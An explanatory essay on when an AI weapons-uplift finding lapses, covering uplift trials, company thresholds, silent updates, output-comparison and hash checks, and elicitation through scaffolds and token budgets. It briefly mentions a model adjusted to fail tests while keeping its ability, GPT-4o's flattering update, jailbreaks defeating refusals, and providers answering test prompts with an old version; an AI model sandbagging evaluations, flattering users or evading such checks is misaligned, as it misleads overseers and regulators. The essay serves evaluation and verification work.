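# How Long an AI Weapons-Uplift Finding Stays Valid: Model Updates, Re-Testing and Verification

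## What a no-uplift finding claims

A no-uplift finding is a dated conclusion, drawn from tests, that a given AI system gives less weapons uplift than a stated threshold. Weapons uplift is the increase in a person's or group's chance of making or using a weapon that comes from access to an AI system. It is measured against a stated baseline, which is the tools and knowledge those people would have without the system, usually a search engine, textbooks and the published literature. Developers and governments measure uplift because large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can explain technical material and correct a beginner's mistakes, and a model that does this for a chemistry student may do it for someone planning an attack. The concern covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as well as cyberattacks.

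The threshold is the level of help that a developer or regulator has decided to treat as dangerous, and each company writes its own. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wordings. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. It reaches Google DeepMind's level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to add expected harm at severe scale. Differences between companies' thresholds can change the finding. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. OpenAI classed its model as High in cyber and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so its model's stronger result triggered nothing under that policy.

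"Uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) identifies at least three meanings: the research organisation RAND means any gain in human performance from AI; the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) means help to bad actors with harmful tasks; and OpenAI, when it uses the term at all, has meant the improvement of one model version over another.

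### How testers look for uplift

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists four kinds of test. Testers use multiple-choice questions to measure what a model knows and infer what it could teach. In agent tasks, the model attempts some of the actual steps using a scaffold, software that lets it plan, use tools and retry. People can also score the model's free-form answers. In a human uplift trial, testers give the model to some participants but not to a control group, and compare how the groups do. Developers also use expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, says in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that automated question sets run quickly but give limited insight, while red-teaming and human trials take longer and need experts but give better evidence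 of real risk.

Developers therefore often start with a comparison that takes little effort. If a new model scores below one they have already cleared, they clear the new one too. This kind of finding depends on the older finding and presumably lapses with it.

Human trials come nearest to measuring uplift as defined above. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Amazon ran on a pre-release model with 527 non-experts. Each participant took the part of an attacker and wrote a plan. One group had only internet search, another had the model from the outset, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which had been written with the model's help. The researchers had decided in advance to call uplift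 material only if the model's effect was statistically significant and at least 10 per cent of the scoring scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. Only the radiological domain showed material uplift, although the specialists rated some of the model's instruction as expert-level in every domain, from 19 per cent in biology to 69 per cent in chemistry. Apparently, a model can give expert-level instruction and still add little to what a motivated beginner finds with a search engine.

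Nobody carried out those plans, so the scores are expert guesses about what would have worked. Laboratory trials have novices do harmless procedures with real equipment. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) separates this "real uplift" from gains in knowledge, but its pilot had too few subjects to yield a statistically significant result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which describes itself as the largest public randomized trial of its kind, explains that such trials are needed because question sets do not show whether novices can get from a model the expertise it displays on a test.

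### Why a government might offer one as proof

Parties to the biological and chemical weapons conventions have promised not to help others acquire those weapons. Once companies on a party's territory sell AI models to the world, its government has the difficult task of showing that the models do not provide such help. A dated test result is one of the few pieces of evidence the government could share without sharing the model, and its companies may already have produced one for their own release decisions. This use is still hypothetical, since no international agreement on AI yet calls for such findings.

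Other states would have two good reasons for caution. First, Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, so outsiders have difficulty verifying whether a model has crossed a threshold. Second, company thresholds mostly concern novices and small teams. In Anterola and colleagues' mapping, state weapons programmes fall outside even the upper thresholds of OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas a treaty ban on assistance would also cover help to states. A company could therefore honestly clear a model under its own policy without establishing whether it would help a state weapons programme.

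### A sentence with six blanks

Written out in full, a no-uplift finding has this form: *this tested configuration, elicited with this effort, gives these users no more than this margin over this baseline, as of this date.*

The tested configuration is the exact combination of weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour), instructions, tools, computing budget and safeguards that the testers examined. Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools, extra computing or further training. Google DeepMind's document sets the aim as the amount of enhancement that a motivated bad actor would apply, but describes how much effort is enough as an open question.

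Take an invented model, Tern-4. Its finding might read:

> As of 1 June, the 2 March version of Tern-4 improves the expert-scored attack plans of people with one university biology course but no biology degree by no more than 10 per cent of the scale, compared with what they achieve using a search engine and published literature. This result applies to the model with the company's standard instructions, web search, ten minutes of computing per answer and no refusal training, after six specialists spent four weeks eliciting its capabilities with prompting and light further training.

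Suppose a company reports a no-uplift finding in June after four weeks of elicitation, then switches to newer weights in July and keeps the product name. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes any test result by its object, population, conditions, outcome and period, and points out that a result for one build does not carry over to a later build just because the name is the same. Even if the weights stay the same, the June finding does not cover what an outside group might achieve with six months of elicitation.

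Tern-4's finding covers beginners, so the answer could differ if a team of trained microbiologists uses the model. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors gain mainly information and troubleshooting, but still lack laboratory skills. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment to turn the same information into operational capacity. State programmes may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but a modest gain could matter more in their hands. The paper recommends that evaluators report uplift separately for each kind of user.

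The baseline can shift too. If a cheap contract laboratory opens to the public, a planning assistant that added little for people without a laboratory may add a good deal for people who can hire one. Whether the baseline should move with the market is disputed. The margin can also change while the model stays the same, for instance if the parties to a ban decide that 10 per cent is too generous and lower it to five.

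The date matters indirectly, unlike the other five blanks. Time alone does not change Tern-4, but the more time passes, the more likely it is that one of the other blanks has changed without anyone noticing.

A changed blank removes the reason for trusting the old answer, so somebody must re-test or argue separately that the difference is harmless. The change alone does not show that Tern-4 has become dangerous. The argument is sometimes easy, as when the computing allowance is cut from ten minutes to five and everything else stays the same.

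"We did not detect uplift" is a weaker claim than "uplift is no more than this margin". Under Gupta and colleagues' rule, a result that fails the significance test counts as no material uplift, but a trial with too few participants would often fail the test even if there were material uplift. Their groups had between 35 and 49 people in each domain. They also corrected for multiple comparisons and required an effect on both new and revised plans, and each of these conditions reduces false alarms but makes real uplift easier to miss. In chemistry, the revised plans did improve on operational measures, but the domain still stayed below the threshold for material uplift. The rule is defensible for a developer deciding what to fix. A government offering a treaty partner proof of compliance would need the stronger claim, which requires the largest uplift consistent with the data to be below the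 margin.

### Unable, or prevented

Tern-4's testers used a version without refusal training, so their result is a capability finding. It means that the model cannot give much help even when it doesn't refuse. A safeguard finding means that the model could help, but refusals, filters or account checks keep users from getting that help. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would start with arguments based on inability and need other arguments once their systems crossed dangerous thresholds.

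For several leading models, the safety claim already rests on safeguards rather than inability, at least at the lower biological threshold. Anterola and colleagues record that Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as over its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 and kept that position for Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and that OpenAI has treated GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as High. Anthropic still judged that Opus 4.7 had not reached its higher threshold, which concerns far more destructive weapons, so the claim for a single model can rest on safeguards at one threshold and inability at another. Amazon's claim also came to depend on safeguards. After the radiological result in its trial, the company trained the model against the weakness, updated its content filter and tested again, and the model scored under the thresholds. That clearance is valid only while those measures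 hold.

The two kinds of finding lapse for different reasons. A capability finding fails when the system gets stronger or users get more out of it, for example through a new tool or further training. A jailbreak, meaning an input that gets round a model's refusals, doesn't affect it, because the testers had already assumed that there were no refusals. A safeguard finding can fail overnight, with no change to the weights, if someone finds a jailbreak and posts it. It also fails if someone steals or publishes the weights, since further training can then easily remove the safeguards, as Google DeepMind's document notes.

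In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer could keep a safeguard finding valid after release. Their hypothetical developer pays a red team to keep attacking the safeguards, estimates risk from the attackers' time and success, and projects that estimate one month ahead. They assume the developer needs a month to repair or restrict the system, though they call the figure arbitrary. The developer also retrains its filters every 24 hours, so the exact configuration the red team attacks is replaced within a day. A finding of this sort therefore applies to the routine of attack and repair rather than to a fixed configuration, and it loses its support if the routine stops.

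### Wrong when made, or out of date

Suppose that in September an outside team runs Tern-4 in a better scaffold and shows that it helps beginners by far more than the 10 per cent margin. If that scaffold first appeared in August, the June finding was right when it was signed and later went out of date. If the scaffold had been public since January and the company's specialists never tried it, the finding was already wrong when they signed it.

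Weak elicitation can produce a false no-uplift finding. Google DeepMind's document cites work by Glazunov and Brand that raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. Human trials can err in the same direction. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that members of a control group may use commercial AI tools after hours, which would raise the group's scores and hide some of the uplift. A developer might also have adjusted the model so that it fails the tests but keeps the ability.

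More frequent testing helps with findings that go out of date, but it does little for a finding that was wrong when made, since a re-test by the same method will probably repeat the mistake. An error in method also casts doubt on findings about other models tested in similar ways. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) advises developers to reassess their confidence in a claim of inability when they learn that comparable methods have under-elicited a capability elsewhere.

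The two failures look the same from outside, and telling them apart afterwards depends on what the testers kept. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends pinning model versions during a study. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners of uplift studies, who said that changing models, shifting baselines and changes in users' skill strained their results. The proposed solutions include versioned snapshots. If the company has stored the March version of Tern-4 and a log of what its specialists tried, an examiner can run the new scaffold on the old model to see whether the capability was there in June. The log will then show whether the specialists missed something available to them.

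Testers cannot run evaluations constantly, according to Google DeepMind's document, so anyone relying on a finding needs a rule for when to re-test. A periodic re-test happens on a schedule, whether or not anything is known to have changed. A trigger is an event that requires a new assessment outside the schedule, such as new weights or a newly published elicitation technique. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found rules on the timing or frequency of evaluation in nine of twelve company policies, and a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities in seven. For Tern-4, the company might promise a re-test every six months and an immediate one after any change of weights. The scheduled re-tests would catch gradual changes that nobody reported, such as users growing more skilled, but a dangerous change could go undetected for almost six months. The trigger would prompt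 a re-test sooner, provided that the company recognises the event and admits to it.

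## Silent updates and the identity of the tested model

A re-testing trigger works only if somebody knows the model has changed. Outsiders usually see only a product name, and a company can replace nearly everything behind it without changing the name. A silent update is a change the company makes without telling users or inspectors.

### What can change behind one name

Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved versions of the weights. The company that makes Tern-4 could switch from its March checkpoint to a May one, or serve both to different customers, without changing the model's name. It could also fine-tune the March weights, meaning train them further, to fix a fault or teach a skill. Fine-tuning can change behavior unrelated to its purpose. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues in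 which fine-tuning on entirely harmless data weakened a model's safety training. Fine-tuning Tern-4 to write better Spanish might therefore make a safeguard finding out of date, even if none of the training data related to weapons.

To save money, companies also compress models by storing each weight with fewer digits (quantization). Compression tends to make a model somewhat less capable, so it is less likely to invalidate a capability finding, but it may weaken the model's refusals.

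Other changes do not affect the model's weights. Most chatbots run with a system prompt, standing instructions that the company places before the user's words. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok chatbot ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

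A service can also route some requests to a different model. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, points out that Anthropic reported that requests to Claude Fable 5 that set off its safeguards could go to Opus 4.8 instead. A tester who sends alarming questions to Fable 5 through the public product may therefore be grading Opus 4.8's answers. This is a fair test of what the public can get, but it provides little evidence of what Fable 5 can do.

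Sometimes even the company doesn't know that its model's answers have changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. One of them sent requests to the wrong servers, and the company admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), citing Anthropic, reports that the bugs affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. A rule requiring companies to report changes would not have helped while the bugs went unnoticed.

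### Dated snapshots and floating names

Some providers sell access to dated snapshots, which are saved versions of a model that the provider promises not to change. Each snapshot's name includes a date. A floating name such as "GPT-4o" refers to whichever version the provider currently prefers.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. An evaluator who tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April, on 26 April and again in mid-May would have tested the old model, the new one, and then the old one again or something close to it, all under the same name. OpenAI had tested the update before release and later said the results looked good, but none of its release tests measured flattery.

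Few researchers record which version they tested. Iacono audited 40 empirical studies of generative AI published between July 2025 and July 2026. Only 7 gave a dated snapshot or something equally precise, while the others used family names or labels such as "ChatGPT". By the time of publication, 35 of the 40 had tested at least one model family that already had a public successor, and only 3 had clearly rerun any of their tests on a newer model. Iacono picked the studies for variety and coded them alone, so 7 in 40 is not an estimate for the whole field. Still, nobody can re-examine a finding about "ChatGPT" the way an examiner could re-examine one about the stored March version of Tern-4.

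A precise model name identifies the tested model only if the provider keeps serving that model under that name. On 29 January 2026 Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. It recorded the switch in a public changelog, but a customer who didn't read it would have gone on using the old name. Even when a snapshot fixes the weights, the provider may still be free to change the filters around them.

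### Testing twice

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of drift, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models behind ChatGPT. Both versions were available as dated snapshots, so the study measured how much a model's behavior can change in three months rather than detecting a silent update. The study is now old, but its lessons about re-testing still hold.

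GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84 per cent in the March version to 51 per cent in the June version. Half of the 1,000 test numbers were prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite, so its score was about what it would get by giving the same answer every time. It had also stopped working through the problem step by step, even when the prompt asked it to. In programming, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without changes dropped from 52 to 10 per cent, mostly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. Once the researchers removed these marks, the June version's share rose to 70 per cent, higher than the March version's.

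An evaluator who looked only at raw scores would have reported a collapse in programming ability when it had grown. The same could happen in a weapons test, where a model might score lower after an update because it answers more tersely, though a little prompting might draw out the same knowledge.

Refusal rates also changed, in opposite directions for the two models. Out of 100 sensitive questions, GPT-4 answered 21 in March and 5 in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2 to 8. A jailbreak popular at the time got GPT-4 to answer 78 per cent of the questions in March and 31 per cent in June, but it still got GPT-3.5 to answer 96 per cent in June.

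Kaplan reports a more recent case, in which Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same floating name in the provider's programming interface (API). They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

For weapons-related capability, the closest thing to a repeated test comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. It ran two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on its simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. The newer checkpoint completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and the older one in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10, so it succeeded nearly as often as the older Mythos checkpoint but only a third as often as the newer one.

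Ten runs of each checkpoint are too few to show that the newer one was twice as good. Suppose the two were equally able, and 9 of the 20 runs would have succeeded whichever checkpoint made them. Dividing the 20 runs at random into two groups of ten would then split the successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided, p about 0.37). Researchers usually want that figure below 5 per cent. On their own, 6 successes in 10 runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent.

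The same proportions over 30 runs each, 9 against 18, would be barely significant at the 5 per cent level. But results vary from one set of runs to the next, so an evaluator needs roughly 50 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from 30 to 60 per cent. With ten runs of each, the chance is about one in eight.

Finding "no significant difference" between ten attempts before an update and ten after it would therefore mean very little. The newer Mythos checkpoint may well have been better. That wouldn't matter for some thresholds. If the threshold is whether a model can finish the attack at all, three completed runs have already met it.

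### Comparing outputs from outside

An outsider who suspects a silent update can compare what the service writes now with what it wrote before. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. For Tern-4 it would go as follows:

1. In June, an inspector sends the service 25 fixed prompts, such as the opening words of encyclopedia articles, asks for ten continuations of each, and stores them.
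2. In September, the inspector repeats the exercise with the same prompts and settings.
3. A program compares pairs of continuations of the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character. It does this within the June set, within the September set, and between the two.
4. If the June and September texts resemble each other less than the texts within each set do, something may have changed.
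5. To see how large a gap chance alone would produce, the program shuffles the texts between the two sets many times and measures the gap after each shuffle. If the real gap is bigger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the inspector concludes that the model has changed.

In simulations with about ten samples per prompt, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting changes such as compression or hidden watermarks. It was much less likely to detect mild compression that halves numerical precision. In summer 2024, the test found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

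*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined the test against a provider trying to cheat. When the provider served a compressed version of a smaller model, the test usually caught it only slightly more often than its 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The test also raised false alarms, because two honest installations of the same model can differ noticeably when they run on different software. False alarms may be the worse problem for an inspector, because a difference in server software is not enough evidence to accuse someone of breaking a treaty.

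Later methods are cheaper and more sensitive. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The 2025 method of Chauvin and colleagues sends a single letter, asks for one token in reply, and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The averages of these probabilities over repeated requests shift visibly after as little as one step of fine-tuning. Checking one service every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents with this method, compared with 146 dollars for Model Equality Testing.

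The team checked 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none in OpenAI's 19 services. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details, so nobody outside those companies knows how many of the 37 were real or what changed. The method also needs the provider to reveal the probabilities, and only 23 per cent of the reachable services on one large marketplace did.

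The 2026 method does not need them. It looks for prompts where two first words are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the weights makes one clearly more likely than the other. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 services for 23 days and identified lasting changes in 8, including Together AI's switch from Mistral to Ministral. The method failed on two services that hide the model's reasoning, because it requires access to the first word the model produces.

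An inspector who holds a trusted copy of the weights can make a stricter check. A model normally picks each word partly at random, with the random choices determined by a starting number called a seed. If the provider discloses the seed, the inspector can rerun the request on the trusted copy and compare the two answers directly. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts this with tests of only whether the outputs are statistically consistent with the right model. States are unlikely to give each other copies of their companies' best models, so this check suits a national regulator better than a treaty partner.

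These tests don't measure danger. They flag a new server in the same way as new weapons-relevant skills, so they are useful for triggering a re-test but can't replace one. A provider could also learn to recognise the test prompts and answer them with a preserved old version, although Chauvin and colleagues think the risk to its reputation would deter most providers.

A test of behaviour can also miss a change in the weights. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, gradually raising the share of harmful advice. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked no worse than after training on correct advice alone until the harmful share reached 90 per cent. When reasoning was switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the share grew. Kaplan used two small open models, and his probes measured willingness to misbehave rather than skill with weapons. If the effect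 carries over to larger models, a safeguard finding made with reasoning on may not hold for a customer who turns it off to save money.

### Fingerprints and attestation

With some cooperation from the company, an inspector can check whether the model's weights have changed without relying on its outputs. A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and changing a single digit in the file produces a different string. Tern-4's testers could compute the hash of the March weights and give it to an inspector, who never has to see the weights. In September, someone the inspector trusts could compute the hash of the company's file and compare the two.

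A matching hash proves that a model file is the same as the one tested, but not that this file is the one answering customers. A mismatch doesn't show how large the change is, because a lightly compressed copy and a heavily retrained one both produce new hashes. The company would have to submit a separate hash for every compressed copy it uses.

Hardware attestation can partly verify which model file a service is running. Some processors hold a secret key, installed by the manufacturer, that the machine's owner cannot read. The processor computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs it with the key. If that program hashes the model's weights before using them, the signed statement ties a particular file to a particular machine. The inspector has to trust the manufacturer, which may be awkward when the chips come from a rival state. A company could also attest some of its machines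 and send part of its traffic to machines it has not attested.

In principle, a mathematical proof that a given answer came from given weights would remove the need to trust the chip. According to the 2025 paper by Chauvin and colleagues, one such system, zkLLM, needed several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. That is far too slow for a commercial service.

The main weakness of weight fingerprints is that much of a tested configuration lies outside the weights. Grok's altered prompts would not have changed the hash of its weights, nor would a looser filter or a new routing rule. Comparing outputs might catch such changes, but only if the inspector queries the product that the public uses, because API access often omits the product's system prompt and filters.

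An inspector could also ask for hashes of the instructions, filters and routing rules, which works if the system does not change. But a developer that retrains its filters daily, like the one in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, would lodge a new hash every day, and the inspector would learn only that something had changed. Nuclear inspectors can more easily maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that an item has not changed since they last verified it, because a sealed container of uranium does not need daily changes. No record kept at the company covers the tools that customers connect to Tern-4, even when the model itself is unchanged.

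## New tools, more compute and better elicitation

Even if a matching hash shows that Tern-4's weights are unchanged a year after the test, a user may get far more out of the model than the testers did. Someone may have connected it to a new tool or written a better scaffold for it. The user may let it work for a day instead of ten minutes, or may have learned to write better prompts. Someone with access to the weights could also train a copy a little further on specialist examples. That would produce a new checkpoint, but one built from the weights the testers cleared.

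### What the same weights can gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to put such gains on one scale. They defined the compute-equivalent gain as how many times more computing the original training would have needed to reach the same score without the improvement. If a model trained with computing C reaches a certain score with a new tool, and a model of the same family needs C′ to reach it without the tool, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the tool raised the score as much as a training run five times as large would have, at least on that benchmark.

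Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the tools improved the small model by as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The extra training took about 0.1 per cent as much compute as the small model's original training. Asking a model to reason step by step matched the effect of more than 9 times as much training compute on many benchmarks, and needed no extra training. GPT-3.5 outscored GPT-4 on a set of programming problems when researchers added a scaffold that searched among possible solutions, which took about 80 times as much compute to run. Light training on carefully cleaned scientific papers let a model with 8 billion parameters beat one with 540 billion on hard mathematics.

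Most of the gains exceeded 5, and the extra training usually cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They took their numbers from papers whose writers had an incentive to choose benchmarks that made a new technique look good, and their formula gave an implausible gain of 1,200,000 for one combination of techniques. Developers have since built several of these techniques into their models, especially step-by-step reasoning, so a tester today shouldn't expect the same gains. The finding about cost is less dated. Few organisations could have paid for the roughly 50 million dollars of computing used to train GPT-4, but a great many could afford to improve it.

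METR (2024), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, system administration and question answering. The raw model succeeded on 5 per cent, and the version OpenAI had trained further succeeded on 30 per cent. METR then added better prompts and tools, plus a second model that chose among eight possible actions at each step. Success rose to 38 per cent, which was not a statistically significant improvement. METR took this as tentative evidence that outsiders cannot easily make large improvements to a model that its developer has already trained well for such work, though it expected that substantial improvement was still possible. Two scaffolds published by others did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a tester who uses a published scaffold may unknowingly lower the model's score.

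### Longer runs

Most tests stop a model after a fixed number of tokens, counting the text it reads, its reasoning and its answers. In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular reported that these limits had begun to distort results for cyber tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models released from November 2025 onwards could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allowed. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

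The same pattern appears on a longer task, a simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over. A human expert would need about 20 hours for its 32 steps. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the older Mythos checkpoint completed an average of 22 steps over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Mythos was still improving at the token limit. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the whole attack on fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that none of them could finish it.

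AISI also expresses ability as a time horizon, the length of task (in expert hours) that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so the higher figure is partly extrapolation. AISI still uses the 2.5 million token budget for its published trend, although its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says this understates what the models can do. It keeps the cap because the newest models otherwise succeed so often that a horizon is hard to calculate, and because a constant cap keeps old and new models comparable. This is sensible for tracking progress, but a government could not use the capped score to show that a model is harmless.

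Larger token budgets don't improve performance on every kind of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five non-cyber benchmarks and ran each task ten times per model.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
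| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied between models by about as much as the average gain. Gains on the two software benchmarks were small because their usual budgets are already large. AISI reports a rise of about 25 per cent on them between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

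On HealthBench, by contrast, using more than 600 times the usual tokens barely improved results. According to AISI, this is because extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak. If that holds for weapons, a bigger token budget should undermine a cyber finding sooner than a finding about biological advice. But HealthBench is a weak proxy for biological weapons, and a model connected to laboratory equipment would also get feedback.

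The larger budgets cost an attacker little. AISI's cyber runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60. Testers pay more in total because they need to run many tasks several times each.

### One model, two scores

The clearest recent example of what a scaffold can do comes from ARC-AGI-3, a harmless set of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by experiment. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, calls its scaffolds harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, published together in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories into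 summaries.

These are the best scores from each harness, at different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 per cent, and at the low setting they were 17.5 and 98.0 per cent. At the maximum setting the better harness cost about 17,000 dollars and the other about 26,000, so a limit on spending would not have kept the score down.

OpenAI had seen the same effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game from scratch each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize ran the Astra tests itself and got a larger jump.

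ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it wants to compare companies' models under identical, minimal conditions, but someone testing for weapons uplift needs to know what a competent user could get from the model. If the games were dangerous tasks and 80 per cent was the danger level, a test with the Standard harness alone would have cleared Astra. That finding would have been wrong when it was signed, because OpenAI already offered both settings to its customers.

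### Why a single test gives a lower bound

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and EU rules on advanced AI, treats a one-time elicitation as a "lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" because progress in scaffolds and elicitation makes the true limit uncertain. Once a model completes a task, its weights are known to be good enough, and later failures don't change that. A failure is evidence only about the tools, prompt and budget used in that test. The best known result for a fixed set of weights can therefore only stay the same or rise over time.

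I would be cautious about treating a test score as a lower bound on what any user will get. A score from ten runs can be too high by luck, and test conditions can be easier than real ones. In half of McFadyen and colleagues' runs, the software told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again, and the researchers counted a run as solved if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A hacker finds out quickly whether an exploit works, but a beginner planning an attack with a chatbot has nobody to check whether the plan would work.

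A finding is hard to use if it doesn't include the elicitation budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. If the danger level were 20 per cent, the same weights would pass on the small budget and fail on the large one. A foreign government that reads only "5 per cent" cannot tell whether the model lacked the ability or ran out of tokens. It cannot interpret a re-test either, because a rise to 30 per cent might come from new weights or from a larger budget. The finding has to give the tokens per attempt, the number of attempts, the tools and scaffold, any further training and any feedback during the run. It should also say whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped.

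Companies differ widely in how much they publish about their elicitation methods. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' reports with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks signatories to match the elicitation that likely misusers could achieve. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described at least some of their methods for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI reported adjusting the computing budget in its cyber and AI self-improvement tests and using tools in its cyber tests, but it did not specify which evaluations used further training, scaffolds or special prompts. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. All of the models compared are now old, and practice may have improved since.

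Outside testers often work under tighter limits than the developer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many outside testers can only send prompts and read the answers, so they cannot find out what further training would add. A treaty inspector with one week and only chat access would probably report a lower, less informative score than the company's own staff.

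### Setting a safety margin

Later users may get better results from a model than its testers did, so a careful tester wants a large gap, called the safety margin, between the measured score and the danger level. METR ran its GPT-4 experiment to learn how large this margin should be. It considered improvements the developer might make before the next round of tests and improvements outsiders might make, particularly if they steal the weights.

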